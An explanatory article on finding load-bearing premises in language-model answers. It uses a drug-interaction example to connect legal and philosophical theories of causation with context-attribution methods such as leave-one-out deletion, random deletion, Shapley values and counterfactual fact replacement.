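# Load-bearing single premises in model reasoning and how to find them

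## What it means for a conclusion to rest on one premise

A language model's answer can draw on many claims, but sometimes it rests on one, without which the model would rarely or never reach its conclusion. That claim is a load-bearing premise. If it is false or out of date, or if someone planted it, the conclusion is unreliable however good the rest of the material is. A dependency test changes or removes a premise, or estimates the effect of doing so, to see whether the conclusion changes. Lawyers, philosophers and statisticians developed most of the ideas behind these tests before language models existed, using cases about fires, elections and poisonings.

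### The grapefruit question

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a new blood-pressure drug is safe with grapefruit juice. A search program fetches three passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Passage A, from the drug's label, warns against taking the drug with grapefruit juice. Passage B, from a hospital leaflet, gives the same warning in different words. Passage C is about how to store the tablets. The model answers that the combination is not safe. The drug is too new for the model to have learned about it in training, and the model would have answered that the combination is safe if both warnings had been missing from the prompt.

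A premise of such an answer can come from four places. It may be in the user's message, for example if the patient mentions that a friend fell ill after mixing the two. It may be in the retrieved text, here passages A, B and C. The model may write it in the reasoning that comes before the answer. Or it may come from the model's weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. For example, a model that learned in training that grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme in the gut wall that breaks down many drugs, can use that fact even if it isn't in the prompt. An investigator can remove a premise from the message, the passages or the reasoning by deleting a sentence, but can't do this for a premise stored in the weights.

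The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Not" has probability 0.9 and "safe" has probability 0.8 after "Not", the answer "Not safe" has probability 0.72. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and the units of that reasoning are called steps. The model uses each step to compute the text that follows, so a mistake in an early step can carry through to the answer.

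A rollout is one complete continuation sampled from a model from a given point in its text. Because the sampling is random, a hundred rollouts from the same prompt might end in "not safe" ninety-four times and in "safe" six times. The definition above includes "or would rarely reach" because removing a load-bearing premise may reduce the ninety-four to five rather than to zero. Researchers often skip the counting and score a passage by how far the answer's log probability falls when they remove it; *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula. The definitions that follow are easier to understand if we pretend that the same prompt always gives the same answer. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes the same simplification for forest fires, saying that probabilities would make the definitions "rather complicated".

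### The but-for test and what it misses

English-speaking courts have a standard question for deciding whether an act caused a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law* gives it as "but for the defendant's action, would the victim have been harmed as she was?" For the chatbot, the equivalent question is whether the model would have answered as it did without passage A.

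*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) formalizes the test by describing the situation as a set of equations. A factor X is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome actually holds but, according to the equations, would not hold if X were set to at least one other value. In a prompt with only passages A and C, setting A to "absent" changes the answer from "not safe" to "safe", while setting C to "absent" leaves the answer unchanged. The test therefore correctly identifies A, but not C, as a but-for cause of the answer.

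With B restored, the model still answers "not safe" if we remove A, because the leaflet carries the warning. It also gives that answer if we remove only B, because the label is enough. Neither passage passes the test, so a strict reading implies that no passage caused the answer, which is absurd. This is overdetermination, where two or more premises would each be enough, so removing any one of them doesn't change the answer.

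Halpern's forest fire example shows how small the difference in set-up can be. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a match. In a dry forest either event is enough to start the fire, so the fire is max(L, MD). In a wet forest both are needed, so it is min(L, MD). When both events occur, the observed facts are the same in the two forests, yet each event passes the but-for test in the wet forest and neither does in the dry one. Passages A and B are like the two events in the dry forest, because either is enough for the conclusion. An observer who only reads the passages can tell that both are present, but not which equation the model follows.

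Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies a contributor, but argues that it identifies too few. In a dependency test, a changed answer is therefore good evidence that the model relied on the passage, but an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the passage or that it had the same support elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that such redundancy is common in long documents, and *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that with redundant evidence the drop from removing a source stays small, whichever source drove the claim. Courts long ago stopped treating the test as decisive in such cases. The encyclopedia entry reports that when two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm alone, courts universally hold both liable.

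A second, less often noticed difficulty is deciding what "without the premise" means. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, she passes the but-for test, because Jane's half dose alone would not have killed him. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have died either way, and neither poisoner passes. The result depends on which alternatives Julie had, even though the actual poisoning is the same. Similarly, a tester who deletes the label's warning is running a different test from one who replaces it with a milder warning ("ask your doctor about fruit juice"), so they may get different results without either making a mistake.

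### Sufficient sets and Mackie's condition

Most theorists handle this by asking about sets of premises instead of single premises. A premise is necessary if the conclusion does not occur without it. A set of premises is sufficient if the conclusion occurs whenever all of them are present. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, call a sufficient set minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. For a model's answer, a minimal sufficient set preserves the conclusion and contains no premise that can be dropped. Passages A and C together are sufficient for "not safe", but they are not a minimal set because C can be dropped. The minimal sufficient sets are A alone and B alone. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for sets of this kind among the steps of written reasoning.

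Sufficiency in this sense describes only which things occur together, and VanderWeele and Robins warn against inferring causes from it. Suppose a certain sound occurs when and only when someone blows a whistle. The sound is sufficient for the blowing because it guarantees that someone blew the whistle, but it did not cause them to do so. Models often produce text that is sufficient in the same way. If the chatbot adds "your pharmacist can suggest another drink" only when it has already answered "not safe", that sentence guarantees that the answer was "not safe" but did not help produce it.

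Real premises often work only in company. Cut the label's warning in two: passage A1 states that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks the drug down, and passage A2 states that grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4. For the sake of the example, let the model know neither fact from training. A1 without A2 gives the model nothing to go on, and so does A2 without A1. Keep the leaflet B in the prompt as well. The model now answers "not safe" exactly when

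(A1 and A2) or B.

Here A1 is not sufficient, and it is not necessary either, since B would do. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this an INUS condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) defines as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Mackie's example was a house fire. A short circuit, oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler system are together enough to burn the house down, and so are an arsonist, petrol and oxygen. The short circuit would not have caused the fire alone, and the house could have burned without it, but the other conditions in the first group would not have been enough without it.

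In Mackie's theory, a factor is a cause if it is at least an INUS condition and the rest of its cluster is present. "At least" covers limiting cases such as the uncut passage A, which is a cluster by itself. So when A and B are both in the prompt, both count as causes of the answer, which avoids the absurd result of the but-for test. The legal scholar Richard Wright built a similar rule for courts, the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set.

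Mackie also needed a way to exclude trivial conditions. Being born is necessary for dying, but nobody lists it as a cause of death. Mackie therefore judged causes against a causal field, a background that stays fixed and cannot itself be a cause. Tests on language models need a causal field too. Removing the patient's question would change the answer more than removing any passage, and *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes scoring methods that give the question too much credit because the output breaks down without it. If the aim is to find out which evidence the model used, the question belongs in the causal field.

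The theory does not settle every case, such as the earlier one of Jane's half dose beside Julie's full one. Jane is not a cause under the NESS test, because any sufficient set must contain Julie's dose, which is sufficient alone. The early definitions by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl count Jane as a cause, but Halpern's later definition does not. A prompt with an explicit label warning and a vague remark about fruit juice raises the same dispute. Dyrkolbotn, who prefers to ask about contributions, thinks intuition gives no stable answer, because most people would excuse someone who gave one per cent of a dose but blame someone who gave ninety-nine per cent.

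### Degrees of responsibility

Under Mackie's condition a premise that is one of two spares and a premise that is one of fifty have the same status. Yet losing the label matters more in the first prompt than in the second. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The degree of responsibility of a premise is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the conclusion depends on this premise in the but-for sense. A factor that is no cause at all gets 0.

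Their standard example is an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by six votes to five, any one of his six supporters could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If Mr. B wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

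In the drug example, if the prompt contains passage A but not B, removing A flips the answer with no other change, so k = 0 and A has degree 1. If the prompt also contains B, removing A flips the answer only once B is gone, so k = 1 and A and B each have degree 1/2. For an older drug whose grapefruit warning the model learned in training, that memory is a third source, so each source has degree 1/3.

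Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree of responsibility also measures fault tolerance. An answer that rests on three independent warnings, each with degree 1/3, still holds if any two are lost. The practical reason to look for a load-bearing premise is that it has degree 1, so one error in it is enough to overturn the answer.

A tester may not know whether the model has memorised the warning. Chockler and Halpern handle this by averaging over the possibilities. If only passage A is in the prompt, and there is an even chance that the model has also memorised the warning, the expected degree for A is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 3/4.

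The measure does lose information. In the split-label example, the answer follows from (A1 and A2) or B. Removing B makes A1 or A2 decisive, and removing A1 makes B decisive, so all three get 1/2. But B alone is enough for the answer, and A1 alone is not. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection with an example of the same structure and proposes the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. To calculate it here, we remove the three passages one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and count how often each passage's removal flips the answer. Removing B flips it in four of the orders, and removing A1 or A2 flips it in one each, which gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These shares fit the facts better, but they can't be compared across prompts, as degrees of responsibility are meant to be.

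The degree of responsibility also depends on how finely one describes what happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the description says only that the bottle shatters if either child throws, each throw has degree 1/2. If it adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Suzy's degree becomes 1 and Billy's 0, because one may now hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about this because it requires Billy, a perfect shot, to miss an intact bottle. If one rules that out, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2.

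Suppose, similarly, that the model's chain of thought quotes the label and goes straight to the answer, and that the model would have used the leaflet only if the label had been missing. The label produced the answer, but the answer would stay the same if the manufacturer withdrew the label, because the model would use the leaflet instead. Halpern considers it a merit that the verdict depends on how the case is described, because this shifts the argument to which description fits the world better. For language models, the choice of description also depends on what one wants to know. Someone tracing a source needs the more detailed description, while someone worried about errors may be better off with the simpler one.

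### Linked and convergent premises

People who study everyday argument have distinguished in a parallel way between linked and convergent premises since the philosopher Stephen Thomas introduced the distinction in 1977. Freeman's *Reply to Yu and Zenker* (2024) illustrates it with a student called Martina. "Martina scored in the 98th percentile" and "anyone who scored in the 98th percentile will get a scholarship" are linked, because one has to take them together to see why they bear on whether Martina will get a scholarship. "Martina scored in the 98th percentile" and "she is a gifted soccer player" are convergent, because each is a reason by itself. Likewise, the two halves of the split label, A1 and A2, are linked, while the label and the leaflet are convergent.

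Hitchcock (2015), in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, observes that refuting one linked premise refutes that whole part of the argument, which saves a critic work. Convergent premises, in Freeman's sense, support a single inference and may be adequate only together. For example, someone might conclude that the economy will recover because the leading indicators are up, the public is confident, and businesses need to invest. Reasons that are each sufficient on their own are separate arguments for the same conclusion, and only these correspond to overdetermination.

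Suppose the prompt contains three patients' reports of dizziness after grapefruit juice but no official warning. Each report is a reason on its own, so the three are convergent. If the model answers "not safe" only when the prompt includes all three, every report is load-bearing. If any two are enough, none is load-bearing, and each has degree 1/2. The argument has the same structure in both cases. Only the model's threshold differs, and a reader can't learn that threshold from the prompt.

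Scholars of argument have had trouble applying the linked-convergent distinction even to human texts. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, describe tests in which the analyst revises a premise and judges whether the argument gets weaker, much like a mental dependency test. They call the problem unsolved, and object that sorting premises this way already requires judging how strong the argument is. Freeman replies that one can see that a premise is relevant without judging how strongly it supports the conclusion. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) concedes that for a given argument there may be no fact about which structure it has. With a model, there is at least a fact about behaviour, which one can find by editing the prompt and running it again. That behaviour need not follow the logic of the text. For example, A1 and A2 are linked in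 the text, but a model that learned about CYP3A4 in training can reach the conclusion from A1 alone.

People who argue about AI safety have turned the same idea into advice on how people should argue. If a critic objects that a plan will fail because of X, and the reply is that X is no problem because of Y and Z, then the plan now depends on Y and Z, and the speaker should flag them, especially if others doubt them. However, five premises at 80 per cent each multiply to about 33 per cent, so listing them candidly can make a view look weaker than an opposing view that also has load-bearing premises but whose defender listed none.

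### Support, truth and dependence

Whether a premise supports a conclusion is a question about the two claims, whether it is true is a question about the world, and whether the model depended on it is a question about the model. A premise can have any two of these properties without the third. If passage A is accurate and the model cites it but would have given the same answer from memory, then A is true and supports the conclusion, but the model did not depend on it. If the label is out of date and no other source carries a warning, then A supports the conclusion and the model depended on it, but A is false. If the storage sheet, passage C, prints WARNING in capitals above its advice about heat, and that word is enough to make the model answer "not safe", then C is true and the model depended on it, but C does not support that answer.

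Having a good reason for a belief differs from holding the belief for that reason, a distinction philosophers study as the problem of the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* retells a case by Keith Lehrer in which a superstitious lawyer believes a client is innocent of murder because of a card reading. The lawyer later finds a complicated and correct argument for the client's innocence, but the crime is so grisly that the argument alone could not overcome the wish to see the murderer caught. Only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because he thought the lawyer does not know the client is innocent if the belief depends on the cards alone. On either view, having a good argument is poor evidence that the lawyer's belief depends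 on it, just as the presence of a good passage in a model's prompt is poor evidence that the model's conclusion depends on that passage.

Theories of basing also suggest ways to test for it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarizes the dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. This is nearly the but-for test. On another account, a belief rests on the reasons the person would give if asked, and the equivalent test for a model is to ask it for its reasons.

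Something can cause a belief without being the reason for it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, spills hot tea in surprise and comes to believe that their leg hurts. They wouldn't have the belief if they hadn't seen Sylvia, but nobody would offer the sight of her as evidence of a sore leg. The capitals in passage C are a similar case. Deleting the passage flips the answer, so a tester who tried nothing else might report that the model had relied on the advice about storage. Keeping the advice and printing the heading in lowercase would show that it had not.

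## Removing passages from the prompt

The simplest dependency test is to delete one passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This works when the prompt has only one source for the fact. When there are two, the measured drop can be zero for each. Researchers usually address this by averaging over many different deletions, but the averages are the same whether the answer required both sources or either one was enough.

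### Leave-one-out scoring

Given the drug prompt with the label's warning (passage A) and the storage sheet (passage C) but without the leaflet, a model might answer "Not safe". The tester keeps that answer fixed instead of letting the model write a new one. One forward pass, or single run of the model over a text, gives the probability of every token in the answer and so of the whole answer, say 0.95. The tester then deletes passage A, runs the model over the shortened prompt followed by the same answer, and gets 0.10. If the tester deletes only passage C, the probability stays at 0.95.

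Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of passage *i* as

log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except *i*).

Passage A scores ln 0.95 − ln 0.10, or about 2.25, so the answer is 9.5 times as likely with the label as without it. Passage C scores 0. Logarithms suit long answers, whose probabilities are tiny. For a two-word answer, the plain difference in probability is easier to follow, and it is 0.85 for A and 0 for C.

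Measuring the probability of one fixed answer means the tester doesn't have to sample dozens of rollouts for every deletion, but the score then depends on the answer's exact wording. If the model would have written "No, avoid it" without passage A, the probability of "Not safe" falls sharply even though the conclusion is the same. Partly for this reason, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* checks whether the model still gets the question right after a deletion.

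Most answers make several claims, and a tester may want the source of only one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores only the words the tester chooses and leaves in place everything the model wrote before them, which can distort the result. Suppose the chatbot writes "Not safe. Grapefruit juice raises the level of this drug in the blood", and the tester scores the second sentence. "Not safe" stays in the text even after the tester deletes the warning from the prompt, and it makes the second sentence more likely, so the label may get too low a score.

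Scoring n passages takes n + 1 forward passes, one on the full prompt and one with each passage removed. Three passages need only four, but scoring a 500-sentence report sentence by sentence needs 501 passes over a long text, which can take far more compute than generating the answer did.

### Two warnings in one prompt

With the leaflet (passage B) back in the prompt, we can compare two models. The one-warning model answers "Not safe" with probability 0.95 if the prompt contains at least one of A and B, and 0.10 if it contains neither. The two-warning model answers "Not safe" with probability 0.95 if the prompt contains both passages, and 0.10 otherwise. Given the full prompt, both models answer "Not safe" with probability 0.95.

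With the two-warning model, deleting either A or B alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.10, so each passage scores 0.85 and is load-bearing. The one-warning model is a case of overdetermination, so both passages score 0. Deleting A and B together lowers the probability by 0.85, which shows that the answer did depend on the warnings.

*One Fact, Many Places* measured how often this matters in practice, using questions about long illustrated documents, where the text or a summary often repeats a number from a chart. Existing benchmarks mark certain places in the document as the evidence for each answer. In 19.5 per cent of the 154 test questions from one benchmark, a required fact also appeared somewhere the benchmark had not marked. This was especially common for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions (54 per cent), compared with 4 per cent for tutorial slides.

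The researchers then masked parts of the documents and asked the questions again. On questions whose evidence also appeared elsewhere in the documents, GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94 per cent of its correct answers when they masked only the marked evidence, and 53 per cent when they masked every copy they had found. Across four models, 41 to 56 per cent of correct answers stayed correct under the first kind of masking but not the second. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap was large for all four. The researchers explain that masking one passage tests whether the model needs that passage, while masking all the copies tests whether it depends on the fact.

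### Getting the same scores with fewer runs

Researchers have done a good deal of work to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts. A model processes text from left to right, so its computations for the text before a deleted passage remain valid, and reusing them saves about half the arithmetic. The tester can also score whole paragraphs first, keep the highest-scoring few, and score sentences only within those. A small model can also replace a large one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion, and scores from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. Together the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster.

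The paragraph shortcut assumes that deleting a paragraph has about the same effect as deleting its sentences one at a time and adding up the scores. On HotpotQA, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption fails for both drug models. The single scores add up to 0 for the one-warning model and 1.70 for the two-warning model, but deleting the sentences together gives a score of 0.85 in both. When most sentences in a dataset hardly affect the answer, the correlation can be high even if the assumption fails on the few prompts with duplicated evidence.

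With the one-warning model, the shortcut can produce a false positive, which is worse than missing a source. If A and B are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, so the tester may choose which to keep by chance. If it keeps only A's, it scores A's sentences in a shortened prompt without the leaflet. Deleting the label's warning from that prompt causes a drop of 0.85, so the warning looks load-bearing, although it isn't in the real prompt.

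In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) answer the question of how few runs could ever be enough. They replace deletion with a setting for each token, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), that controls how much the rest of the computation can draw on that token. The answer's log probability is then a smooth function of these settings, and a Taylor expansion approximates it near the full prompt with a constant, a term for each token, a term for each pair of tokens and so on. The method requires these terms to shrink quickly as their order rises, a condition called stability.

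The algorithm turns all the dials at once in a random direction and calculates how each token's individual slope changes along the way. After repeating this for a number of directions, it can estimate every leave-one-out value from the same measurements. It also estimates which values are least certain and finds those by actual deletion. For a prompt of n tokens and a permitted error ε, the number of runs grows no faster than

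min{n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε}.

For long prompts, the number of runs therefore depends on the accuracy the tester wants rather than on prompt length. But each run takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass because it also computes derivatives.

Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm that accesses the model only through runs of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions of the form wᵀMw, where w is the list of dial settings and M is a symmetric matrix of random numbers. The leave-one-out values of such a function are the diagonal entries of M, and each run reveals only M multiplied by one or two chosen vectors. With too few runs, at least half of the diagonal entries keep an independent random part that no algorithm can predict.

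These bounds describe growth and omit constants, which can be large. With the proof's settings, an ε of 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of failure require over 110,000 runs, so the guarantee saves nothing on a shorter prompt. Proofs of this sort tend to overestimate the runs needed, and the experiment used only eight random directions per trial. In that small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B had to find the colour of a heated ceramic coating in one of twelve short passages. The researchers computed an exact score for the passage containing the answer and sketched the other eleven. The terms of the expansion shrank over the first four orders, but the researchers acknowledge that plain deletion may be faster at this size.

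This speed doesn't help with the drug prompt. The algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores, and for the one-warning model the correct score for each warning is 0. The redundancy between A and B appears in the term for the pair, which leave-one-out scores don't include.

### Deleting passages at random

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced a different method, ContextCite, in 2024, and later papers still compare their methods against it. The tester randomly deletes sentences from the prompt, each with a 50% chance, and records the probability of the original answer. After a few dozen rounds, the tester fits a linear model that predicts the result from a baseline plus a weight for each remaining sentence, and uses each weight as that sentence's score.

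Two details make this work with few rounds. The method fits log(p/(1 − p)) instead of p, because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. It also uses LASSO, a fitting technique that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a few sentences usually account for a given statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99 passes. On three datasets and two small models of the time, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 rounds matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning.

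Random deletion seems to address redundancy because it removes both warnings in about a quarter of the rounds. With enough rounds of the drug prompt, all four combinations of A and B occur equally often, and the fitted weight of A is the average result with A present minus the average with A absent. For the one-warning model, the probability is always 0.95 when A is present. When A is absent, it is 0.95 or 0.10 depending on B, which averages 0.525. A's weight is therefore 0.425, and by the same reasoning, so is B's. This is better than leave-one-out, which gave both a weight of 0.

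The two-warning model gives 0.95 or 0.10 with A present, which averages 0.525, and always 0.10 with A absent, so the difference is again 0.425. Switching to log(p/(1 − p)) changes the difference to about 2.57 for both models, and LASSO shrinks both weights by the same amount. The baselines of the two fits differ (0.31 and −0.11 on the plain scale), but ContextCite returns only the weights.

Checking the quality of the fit doesn't help either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a set of scores partly by whether it ranks random deletions in the right order of effect. On the four combinations of A and B, the rank correlation is 0.82 for both models, which looks respectable. An interaction term, an extra amount for having A and B together, would separate them, but a linear model doesn't have one. The term is −0.85 for the one-warning model, where the second warning adds nothing, and +0.85 for the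 two-warning model. The Antarctica example came out well partly because removing its two important sentences together had close to the sum of their separate effects, so it didn't need an interaction term.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging over every order in which one could remove the passages, works just as well with passages added one at a time. If v(S) is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the passages in S, the value of passage *i* among n passages is

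φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the passages in S come before *i*.

In the drug prompt, the storage sheet never matters, so only the order of A and B does. For the one-warning model, A adds 0.85 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, an average of 0.425. For the two-warning model, A adds nothing if it comes before B and 0.85 if it comes after, which also averages 0.425.

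*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes Shapley values as the only rule that satisfies four axioms, and three of them produce this result. The shares must add up to the total, documents that contribute equally to every combination must get equal shares, and a document that never adds anything must get nothing. In both versions of the drug example, the total is 0.85, A and B are interchangeable, and C adds nothing, so each warning gets 0.425 whichever model produced the answer. Equal shares seem right in both cases if the aim is to divide revenue among publishers, as in that paper. But someone looking for a load-bearing premise needs to know which case it is, and the shares are the same in both.

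Exact Shapley values also require a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages and over a billion for thirty. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, sample M random orderings instead and prove that, when v lies between 0 and 1, the sampling error is at most √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) with probability 1 − δ. They mostly use 50 orderings, though they recommend more. For ten passages and 95 per cent confidence, 50 orderings guarantee an error of at most 0.49, which is larger than the 0.425 at stake in the drug example. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 would take about 4,800 orderings.

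Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by not running the answering model on every subset. A small pre-trained language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with three million parameters computes v from these lists. The researchers trained the network to rank sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting an answer above the others. The method handles redundant sentences better than leave-one-out, which gave duplicated sentences scores near zero in their tests. But its scores estimate which sentences would be useful, and a language model may have used others to produce its answer.

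*MaxShapley* (2025) saves work in a similar way. A second language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. A set of sources gets the rating of its best member on each point, which assumes that one good source is enough. That assumption fits the one-warning model, but the method would also apply it to the two-warning model.

### Scoring only what a passage adds

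Repetition can also make a passage seem more important than it is. If a prompt states the same safety instruction five times, a method that credits every copy makes the instruction look like five independent reasons. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* proposes a method called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), which credits a passage only for what the rest of the prompt doesn't already provide. It scores each passage by the conditional mutual information between the passage and the output, which is how much the passage reveals about the output if you already know all the other passages. Dividing each score by the total over all passages gives that passage's share.

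The main experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The researchers added duplicated, paraphrased or overlapping text and kept only the cases in which the output stayed the same, so that any change in the scores came from the scoring method. They then measured how much each method's credit fragmented when they added copies, with lower numbers being better. Deletion scored 0.73 and RISE 0.50. Attention-based scoring did better than both at 0.29, although the researchers present RISE as the fix. RISE's rankings also changed more than the other methods' when the text changed, with a rank correlation of 0.31 against 0.81 for deletion. The researchers defend this on the grounds that RISE is designed to move credit away from copies.

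A second experiment added overlapping passages to 30 prompts. Attention spread much of its credit over the overlap, scoring 0.84 (lower is again better). RISE and plain leave-one-out both scored 0.014. They also tied exactly on a test of whether removing the top-ranked passages hurt the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. These ties are less surprising given that both methods measure what a passage contributes when everything else is in place.

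It also means that RISE, like leave-one-out, can give repeated passages too little credit, although it avoids giving them too much. The paper proves that two exact duplicates both get a RISE score of zero, so if the leaflet copied the label word for word, neither would get any credit for the answer. In the paper's own example, someone asks the way to a café, two people say to turn left and a third says to take the second right. According to the paper, RISE should credit the first person for the left turn and give the second almost nothing, but the formula treats the first two identically, so both get zero. The paper also claims that adding a redundant passage leaves all the other scores unchanged, which is wrong for the same reason. If the label was the only source of the warning, it had a positive score, and adding a duplicate reduces that score to zero.

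### Combining the tests

The table compares the scores of passage A for the two models.

| Test | One-warning model | Two-warning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in probability when the tester deletes A | 0 | 0.85 |
| Drop when the tester deletes A and B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gain from A alone over a prompt with no passages | 0.85 | 0 |
| Weight of A in a linear fit to random deletions | 0.425 | 0.425 |
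| Shapley value of A | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Deleting A alone separates the two models, but a result of 0 is ambiguous because the storage sheet also gets 0. Deleting the warnings together shows that they matter as a pair. The third row is a keep-only test, in which the tester deletes everything except the passage in question. It shows whether A is enough to produce the answer by itself. A tester needs all three kinds of test, plus a run with no passages.

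In a prompt with only two relevant passages, keeping only A amounts to deleting B, so the keep-only test adds nothing. It is useful when the prompt is long and the tester doesn't know where all the support is. Suppose the tester hasn't noticed a third warning on page 40. With the one-warning model, deleting A, B or both has no effect. Keeping only A still gives 0.95, compared with 0.10 when no passages are kept. The tester can conclude that A is enough and that something else in the prompt is enough too. If the run with no passages had also given 0.95, the likely explanation would have been that the model knew the answer from training.

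*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* turns keep-only and deletion tests into two ratios. Utility is the share of the prompt's benefit that the model recovers from the selected passages alone, and removal impact is the share it loses without them. The paper calculates them from accuracy, but the same arithmetic works for the drug probabilities. For passage A, the one-warning model has a utility of 1 and an impact of 0, while the two-warning model has a utility of 0 and an impact of 1. High utility with low impact means that other passages can supply the same information, and the reverse means that the passage helps only in combination with others. The paper also combines the ratios into a single score, the square root of their product, but this is 0 for both models, so the ratios are better reported separately. In one of the paper's tests on Llama 3 8B, keeping only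 the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM recovered 75 per cent of the benefit, but removing them lost only 38 per cent, which suggests that the rest of the prompt could supply some of the same information.

A keep-only test also needs a standard for whether the answer has been preserved. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, which applies such tests to reasoning steps, distinguishes two standards. The looser one requires the final answer to stay the same, and the stricter one also requires the model's probabilities to stay close to their original values. If the probability of "Not safe" fell from 0.95 to 0.60 with A alone, A would pass the looser standard and probably fail the stricter one.

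Testing every combination of passages isn't feasible for long prompts, since a hundred passages form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If adding a passage never makes the answer less likely, a tester can find one minimal sufficient set with a single run per passage. The tester deletes the passages one at a time and. puts a passage back only if the answer changes without it. With the one-warning model, deleting A first leaves only B in the prompt, and deleting B first leaves only A. Getting different sets from different orders is a sign of overdetermination.

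Another way is to find the copies first and delete them together. *One Fact, Many Places* tested this with copies found by software. It closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one marked place and masking every known copy. A cruder rule, which masked every place containing the key words or number, removed at least as many answers but masked three times as much of the prompt, so some of those answers may have failed because the model lost other material it needed. The paper points out that even a complete set of deletions can't show which copy the model used. If either the warning on the label or the one in the leaflet would have been enough, deleting one, the other or both gives the same results whichever one the model used.

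## Replacing a fact with a false one

A model that learned a fact in training can give the same answer after a tester deletes the passage that states the fact, so deletion can't show where the answer came from. The tester can find out by replacing the fact with a false one. The model took its answer from the prompt if the new answer contains the false version, and from memory if it keeps the true one. Researchers have used this test to show that models answer some questions from memory but still cite a passage, and that citation-checking software misses this.

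### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model learned about an older drug in training. The drug's label (passage A) and leaflet (passage B) both tell patients to stop drinking grapefruit juice three days before the first tablet. When a patient asks how long before the first tablet to stop, the model answers "three days", even if the tester deletes A, B or both. This shows that the model can answer from memory, but not whether it used memory or the passages when both were available.

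If the tester changes "three" to "five" in both passages and asks again, the two sources lead to different answers. The tester could also write "five" in the label and "six" in the leaflet to see which copy the model uses. But the passages would then contradict each other, unlike in the original prompt, and the model may treat contradictory passages differently.

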